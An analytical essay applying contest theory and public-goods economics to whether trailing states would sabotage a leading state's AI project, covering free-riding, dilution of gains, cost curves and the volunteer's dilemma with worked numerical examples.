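# Sabotage of a leader as a public good: when trailing competitors free-ride and when they act together

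## Contests, sabotage and the third competitor

When three or more sides compete for one prize, anything that weakens the front-runner tends to help everyone behind it. Suppose one state leads in building advanced AI and several others trail it. Each trailing state would gain if the leader slowed down, even if it did nothing to cause the slowdown. But slowing the leader takes money and people, may provoke retaliation and may not work, so it is unclear which of the trailing states, if any, would act.

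The question now comes up about AI because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed that rivals can deter any state's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They write that a state should expect to lose its project if "any" rival finds the risk unacceptable, but this does not settle which rival would bear the burden of acting.

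Economists have studied the general problem since the 1980s, mostly in office promotions, lobbying and sport. They use contest theory, the part of game theory about competitions in which everyone spends effort or money but only some win.

### What contestants spend on

In a contest, each side tries to win a prize by spending resources it cannot recover. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, losing bidders keep their money. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) counts patent races, legal disputes, lobbying, job interviews and wars as contests. A race to build an AI system fits the definition reasonably well, since a company that comes second has still spent money on chips and engineers.

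A competitor that loses still has something to sell. The standard model accounts for this by giving losers a smaller prize, so contestants compete for the difference between the two prizes. If second place in AI is nearly as good as first, that difference is small, and competitors have little reason to spend much on closing it.

Contestants can spend in two ways. Productive effort is spending that raises a contestant's own performance: more researchers, say, or better hardware. Sabotage is costly action that lowers a particular rival's performance. Chowdhury and Gürtler keep sabotage apart from punishment and from plain nastiness, because a saboteur expects a material gain from the damage. One of their examples is John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s and employed salesmen whose job was to sell nothing. They followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to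 shop and talked customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. Patterson paid the wages, and the market stayed open for his own machines. (Presumably it also stayed open for any other maker of cash registers whose salesmen Patterson's men were not following.)

Sabotage in this sense need not be secret or illegal. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) gives negative campaigning in elections as an example of legal sabotage. An export ban would also count, provided it slows a particular rival at some cost to the state that imposes it. Most of the models Amegashie reviews subtract the damage from the victim's performance, while in a few, sabotage raises the victim's costs or reduces the value of the prize to the victim.

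### From strength to a chance of winning

To say what sabotage is worth, a model needs a rule that turns the contestants' strengths into their chances of winning. Economists call this rule the contest success function. In the simplest one, a contestant's chance equals its own strength divided by the sum of everyone's strengths:

$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of contestant $i$, $n$ is the number of contestants and $p_i$ is the chance that $i$ wins. The contest works like a raffle in which each unit of strength is one ticket. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, traces this family of rules to work by Gordon Tullock in 1980. In the basic version, strength is the amount a contestant spends on productive effort. To add sabotage, one can let it destroy some of the victim's tickets.

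Three contestants, A, B and C, have strengths of 60, 20 and 20, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. A has a 60 per cent chance, and B and C have 20 per cent each. A is the leader, meaning the contestant most likely to win if nobody sabotages anyone. B and C are trailing competitors, meaning they are behind but still have some chance. If B sabotages A and reduces A's strength from 60 to 40, the total strength falls from 100 to 80. A's chance then falls to 50 per cent, and B's and C's chances each rise to 25 per cent, although only B carried out the sabotage.

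According to Corchón, Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that a slightly more general form of the raffle rule is equivalent to five conditions. Four of them are hard to object to (for instance, more effort helps the contestant who makes it and hurts the others). The fifth, which Corchón thinks is debatable, requires that when one contestant drops out, the rest keep the same odds relative to one another.

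His counterexample is a league of three teams that play each other twice. Team 1 always does better than Team 2 in their two matches, and Team 2 always beats Team 3. Team 1 is equally likely to win both its matches against Team 3 or lose both. It wins the league if it wins those matches, and otherwise Team 2 wins the league on points, so each has a one-half chance. Without Team 3, which could never have come first, Team 1 is certain to win, and Team 2's chance drops from one half to zero.

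In a raffle, then, weakening one contestant helps all the others in proportion to their strength, while in a league it can help one and ruin another's chances. Competition among states might partly resemble a league, for example if a trailing state does well mainly because two stronger ones wear each other down. The raffle is a convention that makes the algebra manageable, and nobody has shown that it describes a race for AI.

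Damage to one contestant also improves the chances of all the rest under the rule that economists who study promotions mostly use instead of a raffle. Under that rule, the best performance wins outright, but luck affects everyone's performance. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) defines each contestant's performance as its output, minus the damage its rivals do to it, plus a random term.

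The last piece is a way to predict what contestants will do. Each one's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, minus what it spent. An equilibrium, an idea John Nash introduced in 1950, is a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. Because this definition covers only changes made alone, several contestants may be stuck in an equilibrium that they would all gain by leaving together.

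### Why the third competitor matters

C gains for free in the example because the sabotage is a public good, which means that it benefits people who did not help provide it and nobody can stop them from benefiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting, so Sally may prefer to wait and let him pay. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it. If Bob reasons the same way about Sally, they may end up without a streetlight even though it is worth more to the two of them than it costs.

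The same thing can happen to B and C. Suppose the prize is worth 100, sabotaging A costs 8, and everyone's productive effort is fixed. Sabotage raises B's and C's chances of winning by five percentage points each. That is worth 5 to each of them, so neither will pay 8 for it, and leaving A alone is an equilibrium. But together they would gain 10, so if they split the cost evenly, each would come out ahead by 1.

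If B and C merge into a single competitor with a strength of 40 and nothing else changes, the same sabotage raises the merged competitor's chance of winning from 40 to 50 per cent. It receives the whole gain of 10 at a cost of 8, so it is better off. The only difference from the first case is that the gain is no longer split between two competitors.

Free-riding cannot arise with only two contestants. Their chances of winning add up to one, so whatever the leader loses goes to its only rival, and there is no third competitor the rival could leave the sabotage to. The rival may still decide that sabotage is not worthwhile, but it will take the full gain into account.

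Much writing about an AI race has this two-sided form. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, for example, Martin and Kelly (2026) treat the race as one between the United States and China, and argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each. Whether two states should both hold back is a different problem from who should spend resources to slow a leader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* draws a similar line between cases where people have to contribute resources and cases where they have to accept a constraint, such as limiting pollution. Sabotaging a leader is a contribution, and in a model with only two states, the trailing state has no other competitor to leave it to.

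The claim that a lone rival gains all the chance of winning that the leader loses assumes that somebody always wins. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that every model of sabotage they reviewed makes this assumption, but that it need not hold in patent races. It need not hold in AI either. If disrupting the leader makes it more likely that nobody reaches the goal, even a lone rival gains less than the leader loses.

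Sabotage also fits the definition of a public good somewhat less well than a streetlight does. Economists usually require that one person's use of a public good leave no less for others, which is more or less true of a streetlight. But B and C have to divide the ten points that A lost, and a fourth contestant would take a share too. This is dilution, the fall in each competitor's gain when the same total gain is split among more competitors.

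One kind of benefit does behave like the streetlight. If the leader's victory would harm every trailing competitor beyond the loss of the prize (a shared danger), then averting that harm helps each of them in full, however many there are. Hendrycks and colleagues describe something like this when they warn that a state which loses control of its AI endangers all the others.

Productive effort does not help C in this way. Suppose B had raised its own strength from 20 to 40 instead of reducing A's by 20. A's chance of winning would again have fallen to 50 per cent, but B's would have risen to about 33 per cent and C's would have dropped to about 17. For the same change in strength, B gains more than twice as much from building as from sabotage, and part of that gain comes from C. Sabotage may well take less effort per unit than building, but it would have to take much less before B preferred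 it.

### From office politics to lobbying

The study of sabotage in contests began with a question about pay. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, took up the claim, common among personnel managers, that narrow pay gaps keep the peace at work. It was far from obvious, since the better workers might resent them. Lazear's answer was that when rewards depend on how workers compare with one another, a worker can get ahead by producing more or by making colleagues produce less, and a smaller gap between winners and losers weakens the second temptation. (It weakens the first as well, which is why Lazear recommended only some narrowing.)

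Lazear was not the first to notice the temptation to sabotage rivals. Münster credits Nalebuff and Stiglitz, who mentioned it in 1983, and Chowdhury and Gürtler list a 1984 paper by Dye next to Lazear's. But later writers adopted Lazear's definition of sabotage as any costly action by one worker that lowers another's output. His remedy is for the employer to shrink the prize for promotion. This applies less well to a race among states, where nobody can set the prize.

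Lazear studied how pay should be set and did not discuss workers who single out their stronger colleagues. Konrad (2000) made the choice of victim central in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, a paper on lobbying. An interest group can spend money to promote its own cause or to damage a specific rival group. Konrad noticed that damaging a rival benefits all of the rival's other competitors as well as the group that paid, and concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, to be expected when there are few contestants.

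## How the gain from weakening one rival is divided among the others

Konrad's phrase "small number" does not specify how small the number has to be. That depends on how much of the leader's lost chance of winning goes to the saboteur, and how this gain compares with what the saboteur put into the sabotage. Under the raffle rule, where a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, a little algebra gives the saboteur's portion of the lost chance exactly.

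### What each rival gains

Let $p_L$ be the leader's chance of winning and $p_i$ the chance of another competitor $i$. Suppose one of the leader's rivals cuts the leader's strength by a fraction $e$, while everyone else's strength and everyone's productive effort stay the same.

The leader held a fraction $p_L$ of the total strength, so the total shrinks by a fraction $e \times p_L$. Competitor $i$ now has the same strength out of a smaller total, and its chance rises from $p_i$ to $p_i/(1 - e\,p_L)$. The difference is its gain:

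$$\Delta p_i = \frac{e\,p_i\,p_L}{1 - e\,p_L} \approx e \times p_i \times p_L$$

The approximation is good for small cuts, since the denominator is then close to one.

The rivals' chances add up to $1 - p_L$, so their gains add up to about $e \times p_L \times (1 - p_L)$. The leader loses exactly what they jointly gain, because all the chances still have to sum to one. Dividing $i$'s gain by the joint gain gives $i$'s share:

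$$\text{share of } i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_L}$$

A competitor with a quarter of the rivals' combined strength gets a quarter of the gain, whether the cut is large or small and no matter who carried out the sabotage.

The proportional split is specific to the raffle. In a contest like Corchón's league, the others' gains and losses would still add up to the leader's loss, but they could be divided quite differently.

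The joint gain also depends on how far ahead the leader is. The product $p_L \times (1 - p_L)$ is largest when the leader has an even chance of winning, and it shrinks as the leader's victory becomes more certain. If the leader has 90 per cent of the total strength, a sole rival that removes a tenth of the leader's strength raises its own chance of winning by only about one percentage point. So a rival that is very far behind may not find a modest operation worthwhile even when it would keep the whole gain.

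### One operation, one leader, different numbers of rivals

Suppose the prize is worth 100. The leader has a strength of 60, and the trailing competitors have a combined strength of 40. An operation that costs 1 would reduce the leader's strength by a tenth, from 60 to 54, and can happen only once.

The total strength falls from 100 to 94. The leader's chance drops from 60 per cent to about 57.4 per cent, and the rivals' combined chance rises from 40 per cent to about 42.6 per cent. With a prize of 100, that is worth 2.55 to the rivals together. The approximate formula gives 2.4, which is slightly too low for a cut of this size. The operation costs less than half of the rivals' joint gain, however many rivals there are, but their number affects how much of the 2.55 each one receives.

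| Trailing competitors | Gain to each | Net result for one that pays alone | Net result for each if they split the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with strength 40 | 2.55 | +1.55 | +1.55 |
| Two with strength 20 | 1.28 | +0.28 | +0.78 |
| Four with strength 10 | 0.64 | −0.36 | +0.39 |

A single rival would carry out the operation. With two rivals, either would still come out ahead by acting, but each would much prefer to let the other act and keep its own 1.28 in full. With four rivals, each would gain only 0.64 from an operation that costs 1, so none of them acts and the leader is safe, even though all four would be better off if they split the cost equally.

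Dilution of the gain among four rivals protects the leader only when the operation costs between 0.64 and 2.55. If it cost less, any one of the four would carry it out alone. If it cost more, even the four together would lose more than they gained.

Whether a rival has reason to act depends on the saboteur's expected loss relative to the prize. If the prize were worth 160 instead of 100, each of the four would gain 1.02, which is more than the expected loss of 1, and would have reason to act. People who think the winner of an AI race would gain something enormous should therefore expect free-riding to prevent less sabotage than in this example. But the expected loss has to include everything the saboteur would suffer, including retaliation, and that could be enormous too.

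If a competitor can repeat the operation, the result also depends on how much each repetition weakens the leader. If each repetition costs 1 and removes a tenth of the leader's remaining strength, no single repetition is ever worth more than about 0.66 to one of the four, so none of them will start. If each repetition instead removes another 6 units at the same cost, ten repetitions would eliminate the leader at a cost of 10 and raise every remaining competitor's chance from 10 to 25 per cent, which is worth 15 to each. One of the four would therefore be willing to bear the full cost alone. Under the raffle rule, each successive cut of a fixed size is worth more than the last, so how much sabotage occurs depends heavily on how quickly its costs rise.

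### Why building up one's own strength is different

Productive effort, unlike sabotage, benefits only the competitor who makes it. If competitor $i$ raises its own strength by a small fraction $f$, its chance of winning rises by about $f \times p_i \times (1 - p_i)$, and every other competitor's chance falls.

Suppose that a competitor in the example adds 6 units to its own strength instead of removing 6 from the leader's. A sole rival with a strength of 40 would gain 3.40 percentage points, compared with 2.55 from sabotage. One of two rivals with a strength of 20 each would gain 4.53, compared with 1.28, and one of four with a strength of 10 each would gain 5.09, compared with 0.64. Of those 5.09 points, 3.40 come from the leader and 1.70 from the other three trailing competitors. As the trailing side splits into more competitors, sabotage becomes less attractive to each of them and building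 their own strength becomes more attractive.

For small changes, adding a unit of strength to one's own side is worth $(1 - p_i)/p_i$ times as much as removing a unit from a rival. This ratio is 1.5 for a competitor with a 40 per cent chance of winning, 4 at 20 per cent and 9 at 10 per cent. A competitor with a 10 per cent chance would therefore prefer sabotage only if a given amount of money could remove more than nine times as much strength from a rival as it could add to the competitor's own side.

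The promotion models, in which the best performance always wins but depends partly on luck, give a similar result. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that producing more makes a worker more likely to outperform every colleague, while sabotaging one colleague makes the worker more likely to outperform only that one. They apply the same reasoning to firms that consider outside candidates for a post. An employee can outwork an outsider but cannot sabotage one, so the firm's openness to outsiders shifts its employees towards productive effort.

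*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) gives the exact relationship for three contestants. The increase in a contestant's chance of winning from a little more productive effort equals the increase from sabotaging one opponent plus the increase from sabotaging the other, because raising one's own performance by one unit improves one's position against each opponent by one unit. If the two opponents are equally strong, sabotaging one of them raises the chance of winning half as much as the same amount of productive effort.

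By the same argument, in a larger contest with $n$ equal contestants, productive effort is worth $n - 1$ times as much as sabotage of a single rival. The raffle ratio $(1 - p_i)/p_i$ also equals $n - 1$ when each contestant's chance of winning is $1/n$, so the two rules agree for equal contestants.

### Why more contestants need not mean more spending

Konrad was interested in lobbying, where a main question is how much the contestants spend in total. Without sabotage, the usual result is that total spending rises with the number of contestants. In a raffle among equals for a prize of 100, total equilibrium spending is 50 with two contestants, about 67 with three and 80 with five.

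According to Amegashie's 2013 survey, Konrad showed that total spending may no longer rise with the number of contestants once they can sabotage each other. Dilution, which Konrad called the dispersion effect, leads contestants to cut back on sabotage as their number grows. This lowers total spending, but the stronger competition raises it, so the total can rise or fall. Konrad also found that the possibility of sabotage may increase lobbying effort and the dissipation rate, the fraction of the prize's value that contestants use up in fighting over it.

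Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, follows Konrad's approach in a model simple enough to put numbers on this. A contestant's performance is its effort divided by one plus the total sabotage it suffers, so the first unit of sabotage against an undamaged rival halves that rival's performance. Both effort and sabotage cost 1 per unit. For $n$ equal contestants and a prize worth $W$, Stäbler's solution is

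$$\text{effort} = \frac{(n-1)\,W}{n^2}, \qquad \text{sabotage} = \frac{W}{n^2} - \frac{1}{n-1}$$

for each contestant, with sabotage at zero whenever its formula would give a negative number.

With a prize of 100, each of two contestants spends 25 on effort and 24 on sabotage. With three contestants, the amounts are 22.2 and 10.6, and with five they are 16 and 3.75. Effort falls by about a third between two contestants and five, while sabotage falls by more than four fifths. (Participants in Stäbler's laboratory experiment didn't cut back nearly as much as this.)

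Total spending is $W - n/(n-1)$, which is 98 for two contestants, 98.5 for three and 98.75 for five, so competitors spend almost the entire prize however many there are. The extra effort from newcomers is almost exactly offset by a fall in everyone's sabotage. The waste is much greater than without sabotage in small contests but only somewhat greater in larger ones, because total spending without sabotage rises from 50 with two contestants to 80 with five.

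These figures do not strictly form an equilibrium when there are more than two contestants. At Stäbler's solution, no contestant gains by slightly adjusting either its effort or its sabotage, but a larger change can raise its payoff. With three contestants and a prize of 100, each has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one of them stopped sabotaging altogether and cut its effort to about 7, it would get 0.60. Because this gain is tiny and comes from even less sabotage, the broad pattern is probably right, but the precise amounts should not be relied on heavily.

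### Sabotage that makes a rival's effort more expensive

The sabotage considered so far destroys strength that the victim has already invested in. Sabotage can also make new strength more expensive to acquire. If a state cuts off a rival's access to advanced chips, the rival can carry on, but each unit of progress costs it more, so it will probably make less progress.

Amegashie (2012), in *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests*, studied sabotage of this kind in a two-stage contest. Contestants first decide how much to raise their rivals' costs, then choose their productive effort knowing everyone's costs. When the prize is small, nobody sabotages, and productive effort rises with the prize. Once the prize exceeds a certain value, productive effort stops rising, and contestants respond to further increases only with more sabotage.

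That threshold result comes from a contest between two players. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that the model has no general algebraic solution for larger contests, so Amegashie used numerical simulations. In the simulated contests with many players, nobody spent anything on sabotage.

A simpler calculation with the raffle rule gives some idea of why. Take $n$ identical contestants with a prize of 100, and suppose one of them raises a single rival's cost per unit of effort by a tenth. Everybody then chooses their productive effort afresh. In equilibrium, a contestant's chance of winning is

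$$p_i = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

where $c_i$ is its cost per unit of effort, and its expected payoff after subtracting its spending on effort is $100 \times p_i^2$. With two contestants, the saboteur's payoff rises by 2.44. With three it rises by 1.48, with four by 0.95 and with five by 0.65. If the sabotage costs 1, it is worth starting when there are two or three contestants and not when there are four or more. Every bystander's payoff rises by the same amount as the saboteur's, and the bystanders pay nothing.

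The earlier examples held everyone's productive effort fixed, which is unrealistic because a competitor might work harder or relax after a setback to the leader. Here everyone adjusts their effort, and dilution still prevents sabotage in all but the smallest contests. As before, a prize of 1,000 instead of 100 would move the cutoff to a considerably larger number of contestants.

### When one act hits every rival

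In all these examples except Stäbler's model, the saboteur picks one victim. MAIM fits this assumption because it concerns threats to disrupt a particular state's project. But a state that bought up most of the world's supply of some scarce component would slow all its rivals at once.

In the earlier example, the leader has a strength of 60 and the four trailing competitors have 10 each. If one of the four reduces everybody else's strength by a tenth, the leader falls to 54 and the other three to 9 each, which brings the total to 91. The saboteur's chance of winning rises from 10 to 10.99 per cent, a gain of 0.99 percentage points instead of the 0.64 it would have gained by hitting only the leader. The other three each drop to 9.89 per cent. Their own losses outweigh their benefit from the damage to the leader, so they have no gain to free-ride on. Cutting everyone else's strength by a tenth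 has the same effect on the chances of winning as raising one's own strength by a ninth.

Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that the public-good problem disappears when sabotage reduces the output of all opponents. For example, in a raffle among equally strong contestants with a prize of 100, an operation that costs 1 and cuts one rival's strength by a tenth is worthwhile with three contestants but not with four. If the same operation cuts every rival's strength by a tenth, it is worthwhile with up to nine contestants.

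Stäbler argues that the problem does not disappear completely, because a contestant still profits from the sabotage that others direct at its competitors. In his model, each unit of sabotage hits every opponent, but sabotage still falls much faster than effort as the contest grows. This happens because damage from different saboteurs accumulates on the same victims, and each further unit does less harm. A contestant therefore has less to add when several others have already weakened the leader.

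The two positions are compatible. Chowdhury and Gürtler are right that a bystander does not gain when another competitor sabotages everyone, at least under the raffle rule. But the sabotage still gives the bystander less reason to attack the leader, as Stäbler argues. A competitor that sabotages all its rivals therefore keeps more of the benefit, but it may still do less sabotage if it expects others to have weakened the same rivals already.

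## How much sabotage is left when everyone waits for the others

Free-riding supports two different claims about sabotage. The first is that trailing competitors do less of it than the joint optimum, the amount that would maximise their combined payoff. The second is that total sabotage falls as more competitors join. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) quotes a 1965 book in which the economist Mancur Olson made both claims about collective goods. The larger a group is, he wrote, the further it falls short of the best supply, and the less likely it is to obtain "even a minimal amount". Chowdhury and Gürtler make the second claim about sabotage, writing that its provision "declines" with more players.

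The first claim holds in most cases. The second depends on the cost of sabotage, because if a group's joint optimum rises, the group can fall further short of it while doing the same amount of sabotage.

The earlier example can separate the two. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100, and each of $m$ equal rivals gains $1/m$ of whatever chance the leader loses. The figures from this example are illustrations calculated for this report, not estimates from a published study.

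### When every unit costs the same

The operation in the earlier example removed a tenth of the leader's strength at a cost of 1 and was worth 2.55 to the rivals combined. Suppose that smaller cuts cost proportionally less and that the rivals can remove at most a tenth in total.

As before, one rival would remove the full tenth, and two would remove the same amount between them. With three rivals, each would gain only 0.85 from a cut that costs 1, so none would do anything. Adding a third rival therefore reduces sabotage from the maximum to zero, although rivals acting together would do best to remove a tenth however many there were.

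Rivals sabotage the leader only when there are fewer of them than the joint gain divided by the cost. That ratio is 2.55 here, so free-riding doesn't reduce sabotage when there are two rivals but eliminates it when there are three.

Without the limit of a tenth, a single rival might find it worthwhile to eliminate the leader, as in the earlier example of repeated operations.

### When each further unit costs more

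A constant cost per unit of sabotage is a strong assumption, because a state would probably start with the least costly ways of slowing the leader, and then need scarcer specialists and run a greater risk of retaliation. Suppose instead that a rival's cost grows with the square of the amount it removes, so that removing 1 per cent of the leader's strength costs 0.06, removing 2 per cent costs 0.24 and removing 4 per cent costs 0.96. Each percentage point removed is worth about 0.24 to the rivals together, and for small cuts the damage done by different rivals adds up.

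A sole rival sabotages the leader until a little more sabotage would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when the leader has lost 2 per cent of its strength. If there are two rivals, each gets half the gain and stops after taking away 1 per cent. If there are four, each gets a quarter of the gain and stops at half a per cent. The leader's total loss is 2 per cent in all three cases.

The joint optimum does change. If four rivals maximised their combined payoff, each would count the whole gain of 0.24 and remove 2 per cent, for a total of 8 per cent. Acting separately, they remove only a quarter of that total, and their combined payoff is 0.42 instead of 0.96. With $m$ rivals, the fraction is $1/m$.

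Other cost curves give other answers. Let $G$ be the joint gain from a unit of sabotage, and let the cost of one more unit be $k s^{\alpha}$ for a rival that has already supplied $s$. Each rival stops where its own gain, $G/m$, equals that cost, so the total is

$$S = m\left(\frac{G}{mk}\right)^{1/\alpha} = m^{\,1-1/\alpha}\left(\frac{G}{k}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The joint optimum is $m\,(G/k)^{1/\alpha}$, and the rivals supply a fraction $m^{-1/\alpha}$ of it. The table compares four rivals with one, with the amount a sole rival supplies set to 1.

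| Cost of one more unit grows | Total from four rivals | Joint optimum for four | Fraction supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the square root of the amount ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.25 | 4 | 1/16 |
| in proportion to the amount ($\alpha = 1$) | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| with the square of the amount ($\alpha = 2$) | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, four free-riding rivals do twice as much damage to the leader as one rival does, even though they carry out only half the sabotage that would be best for them as a group.

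Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found the same dividing line in a model of lobbying groups that compete with each other. If the cost of effort rises at least as steeply as a quadratic function, larger groups do no worse than smaller ones even when the members have to divide the prize among themselves. If it rises less steeply, larger groups can still do better, provided enough of the prize is of a kind that every member enjoys in full. (Escape from a shared danger would be a prize of this kind.)

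Olson's argument corresponds to a constant cost. Esteban and Ray think this is reasonable for a lobby that can borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate, but not for one that relies on its members' time, because each member has only 24 hours in a day. A rich state might be able to buy more computing power or hire more contractors at a fairly steady price. It can't get experienced staff or other governments' tolerance that way, so I expect rising costs to be more realistic for sabotage.

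The quadratic example also assumes that every rival has its own supply of cheap first steps. That is reasonable for four states that each have a capable intelligence service, but less so if one bloc breaks into four and its capacity for sabotage is divided too. Each fragment's costs then rise four times as fast, so each removes only an eighth of a per cent. The total falls from 2 per cent to half a per cent, while the joint optimum stays at 2 per cent. In both cases the rivals supply a quarter of the joint optimum, but the leader benefits only when a bloc breaks up, not when it faces four full-sized saboteurs instead of one.

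Fixed costs, which a rival bears in full however little it does, can bring back the sudden stop. In the quadratic example, a rival's own sabotage earns it a net 0.06 with two rivals, 0.027 with three and 0.015 with four. With a fixed cost of 0.03, two rivals sabotage as before, but three or more do nothing. Pecorino and Temimi (2008) established the general result in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*. They confirmed that Esteban and Ray's finding holds for ordinary public goods, then added small fixed costs and found that large groups again fail to provide the good if its benefit is sufficiently rival, meaning one member's share reduces what is left for others. A leader's lost chance of winning is about as rival as a benefit can be, and sabotage surely has fixed costs, since even a minor act exposes a state to discovery.

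Many models of sabotage cannot show such a stop because they assume an equilibrium in which everyone does at least some sabotage. Münster notes that most of the literature makes this assumption because the general problem is so hard to solve.

### When one operation is enough

Sometimes a second act of sabotage adds nothing to the first, for example when the first has already disabled the facility that both target. The rivals then face the problem that Diekmann (1985) described in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone benefits if at least one person acts and loses if nobody does, but each person who acts bears the burden of acting. Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic light and wonders whether somebody else has already reported it.

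Let $b$ be each rival's gain from the operation and $c$ its cost, with $c$ smaller than $b$, so that any rival would act if it knew that nobody else would. Suppose that the rivals decide at the same time and each stays out with the same probability $q$. A rival that acts gets $b - c$ for certain. A rival that stays out gets $b$ unless all $m - 1$ others stay out too, so its expected payoff is $b(1 - q^{m-1})$. Neither choice can be better than the other, or everyone would make it, so the two payoffs must be equal. This gives $q^{m-1} = c/b$, and the chance that nobody acts is

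$$q^m = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{m/(m-1)}$$

This is called a mixed equilibrium because each player mixes two choices at random. Suppose the operation again removes a tenth of the leader's strength but now costs only 0.25. The last column shows what would happen if each rival still gained 1.28 regardless of the number of rivals.

| Trailing competitors | Gain to each | Chance that a given rival acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that nobody acts, without dilution |
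|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.28 | 80% | 4% | 4% |
| Four | 0.64 | 27% | 29% | 11% |
| Eight | 0.32 | 3% | 76% | 16% |

Going from two rivals to four raises the chance that nobody sabotages the leader from 4 to 11 per cent, because there are more rivals to wait for. Dilution, the division of the gain among more rivals, raises it further, to 29 per cent. Without dilution the chance would never exceed about 20 per cent, however many rivals there were, but with it the chance reaches 100 per cent at eleven rivals, because each one's gain is then smaller than the cost. So most of the protection that a leader gets from a large field comes from dilution rather than from rivals waiting for each other.

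The rivals also waste effort, since with two of them there is a 65 per cent chance that both carry out the operation. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance of inaction rises with the number of players even without this duplication, when only one of those who volunteer has to act. In the example, picking one volunteer by lot would lower the chance of inaction to about 1 per cent with two rivals and 13 per cent with four.

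### How far to trust the mixed equilibrium

The 29 per cent figure depends on strong assumptions. The rivals have to be identical, know each other's costs and gains, and decide without seeing what the others do. Each also has to act with exactly the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, although any other probability would serve it equally well. If the rivals are unequal, the calculation implies that the one with the lowest cost is the least likely to act. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) considered this very implausible.

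The same game has other equilibria, in which one particular rival always acts and the rest never do. With four rivals and a cost of 0.25, the one that acts nets 0.39 and each of the others gets 0.64. The operation is certain to happen and nobody duplicates it, so the rivals reach their joint optimum even though three of them free-ride. Every rival expects 0.39 in the mixed equilibrium, so the volunteer is no worse off here and the others are better off. But there are four of these single-volunteer equilibria, and each rival prefers the three in which another rival acts. Diekmann points out that players usually cannot reach one of these equilibria without coordination.

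A known order of moves can settle who acts. If the rivals decide one after another and each sees what the earlier ones did, the last will act if nobody else has. The earlier ones can foresee this and wait, so the last rival carries out the operation alone. This requires everyone to know who has the last chance, which is doubtful when nobody knows how close the leader is to winning. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, studied a related problem, in which several potential victims can each neutralise some of the raiders who threaten them. The number of raids depended critically on the order in which the victims decided, and was lowest when the least attractive target went first and the most attractive last.

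Suppose instead that each rival's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.5, and only that rival knows it. Rivals with low costs act and those with high costs wait. The chance that nobody acts is about 8 per cent with two rivals and 18 per cent with four. The number of rivals matters less than when everyone's cost is 0.25, because a larger field is more likely to include somebody with a low cost. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, found that with private costs the chance of success may rise over some range of group sizes and fall over another, while the average member's welfare always increases with group size. Their result is for a benefit that members don't have to divide, so it does not carry over directly to a contest.

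Other changes can reverse the effect of group size. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that players have some dislike of not knowing the odds they face (ambiguity aversion). In that model, large groups contain some members who always volunteer, so the good is certain to be provided. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) instead assumes that each volunteer's cost falls steeply as others join in. If the initial cost is low enough, larger groups are more likely to succeed. Sabotage could work like this if a leader would punish a lone attacker but could not retaliate against five states at once.

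But states may care about their position relative to one another. Konrad and Morath (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations*, observe that volunteering never improves a player's payoff relative to the others, who receive the same benefit without giving anything up. In their model of long-run competition between strategies, the strategy of volunteering less often therefore has the advantage. A trailing state that worries about the other trailing states as well as the leader has a similar reason to hold back from sabotage.

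### When success takes several contributors

Some kinds of sabotage work only if several competitors take part. This can reduce free-riding, because a competitor whose contribution is essential cannot leave the sabotage to the others.

The operation described earlier costs 1 in total, and none of the four rivals would carry it out alone because each gains only 0.64. If it instead needs a contribution of 0.25 from every rival, one that expects the other three to contribute will do so too, because the operation would fail without it. Each rival then has a net gain of 0.39. The total cost and total gain are the same as before, so the rivals act only because they can no longer free-ride.

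There is also an equilibrium in which no rival contributes, since a single contribution would be wasted. A rival will contribute only if it thinks there is at least a 39 per cent chance that all three others will. If the others decide independently, it must be about 73 per cent confident that each of them will contribute.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analysed the case in which a group needs more than one contributor but not all its members. Contributors do not get their money back if the attempt fails. A contribution makes a difference only when it is pivotal, meaning that exactly the right number of others contribute. If success takes $k$ contributors out of $m$ and each contributes with probability $p$, a member is willing to contribute when

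$$b \times \binom{m-1}{k-1}\,p^{\,k-1}(1-p)^{m-k} \ge c$$

The expression after $b$ is the chance that exactly $k-1$ of the other members contribute.

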